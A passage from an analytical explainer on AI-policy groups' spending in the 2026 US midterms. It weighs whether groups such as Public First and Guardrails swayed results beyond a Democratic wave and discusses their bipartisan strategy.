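| Tomorrow Together, opposing | Husted and five other Republicans | All lost |

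Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat. In October, Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him.

Senator Ricketts of Nebraska is a weak example of Public First's influence. Its Republican arm had spent about $250,000 on him by spring, while crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn, according to White.

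Guardrails and Tomorrow Together together claimed 11 defeats in 11 attempts. Both had targeted Husted, so the number of defeated candidates was ten.

### Separating the money from the wave

A forecaster could have predicted most of these results from party labels alone. Assuming that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the correct result for eight of Public First's nine races and for nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails and Tomorrow Together sought to defeat. The exception among those ten is Gomez, a sitting Democrat. A Democratic wave does not explain his loss, so his race is better evidence that the spending mattered, though voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

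The groups also chose their races, and a group can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. According to White, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. A better test of the effect of the AI groups' money would compare their candidates' margins with those of similar candidates in similar districts who received none of it.

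The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret, because a victory won with help from an advertisement that doesn't mention AI shows little about what voters want done about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that those paid for by AI groups often did not mention AI. In Texas, Public First's two arms presented Trump favourably to Republican voters and critically to Democratic ones.

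In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, including the cost of living and government corruption. Hiscott and Hendrycks' *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, concluded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but those votes were about particular buildings and their effects on nearby communities.

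### The case for backing both parties

Public First's approach depends on having allies in whichever party holds power. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Only one of the five winning candidates Gage lists as backed by the group was a Republican, and crypto money helped him more than Public First's did.

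The defeats are poor evidence that Republican voters reject candidates who favour AI safeguards, because Republicans with other views on AI also lost. But they do mean that the money gained few Republican allies in the new Congress. Months earlier, a reader of Transformer had objected that Public First was supporting pro-Trump conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety over more moderate Republicans. If that was true of some of its candidates, electing them might not have added votes for AI safeguards.

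Public First still has a practical reason to seek Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future also points out, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes before January 2029. A strategy like Guardrails', which makes AI a partisan issue, may win elections in a good year for Democrats but will not supply the Republican votes needed to pass a bill.

Two days after the election, Spicer (2026), Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. Carson said of Public First that it "showed our might", and Leading the Future said it was committed for several elections and looked ahead to 2028.
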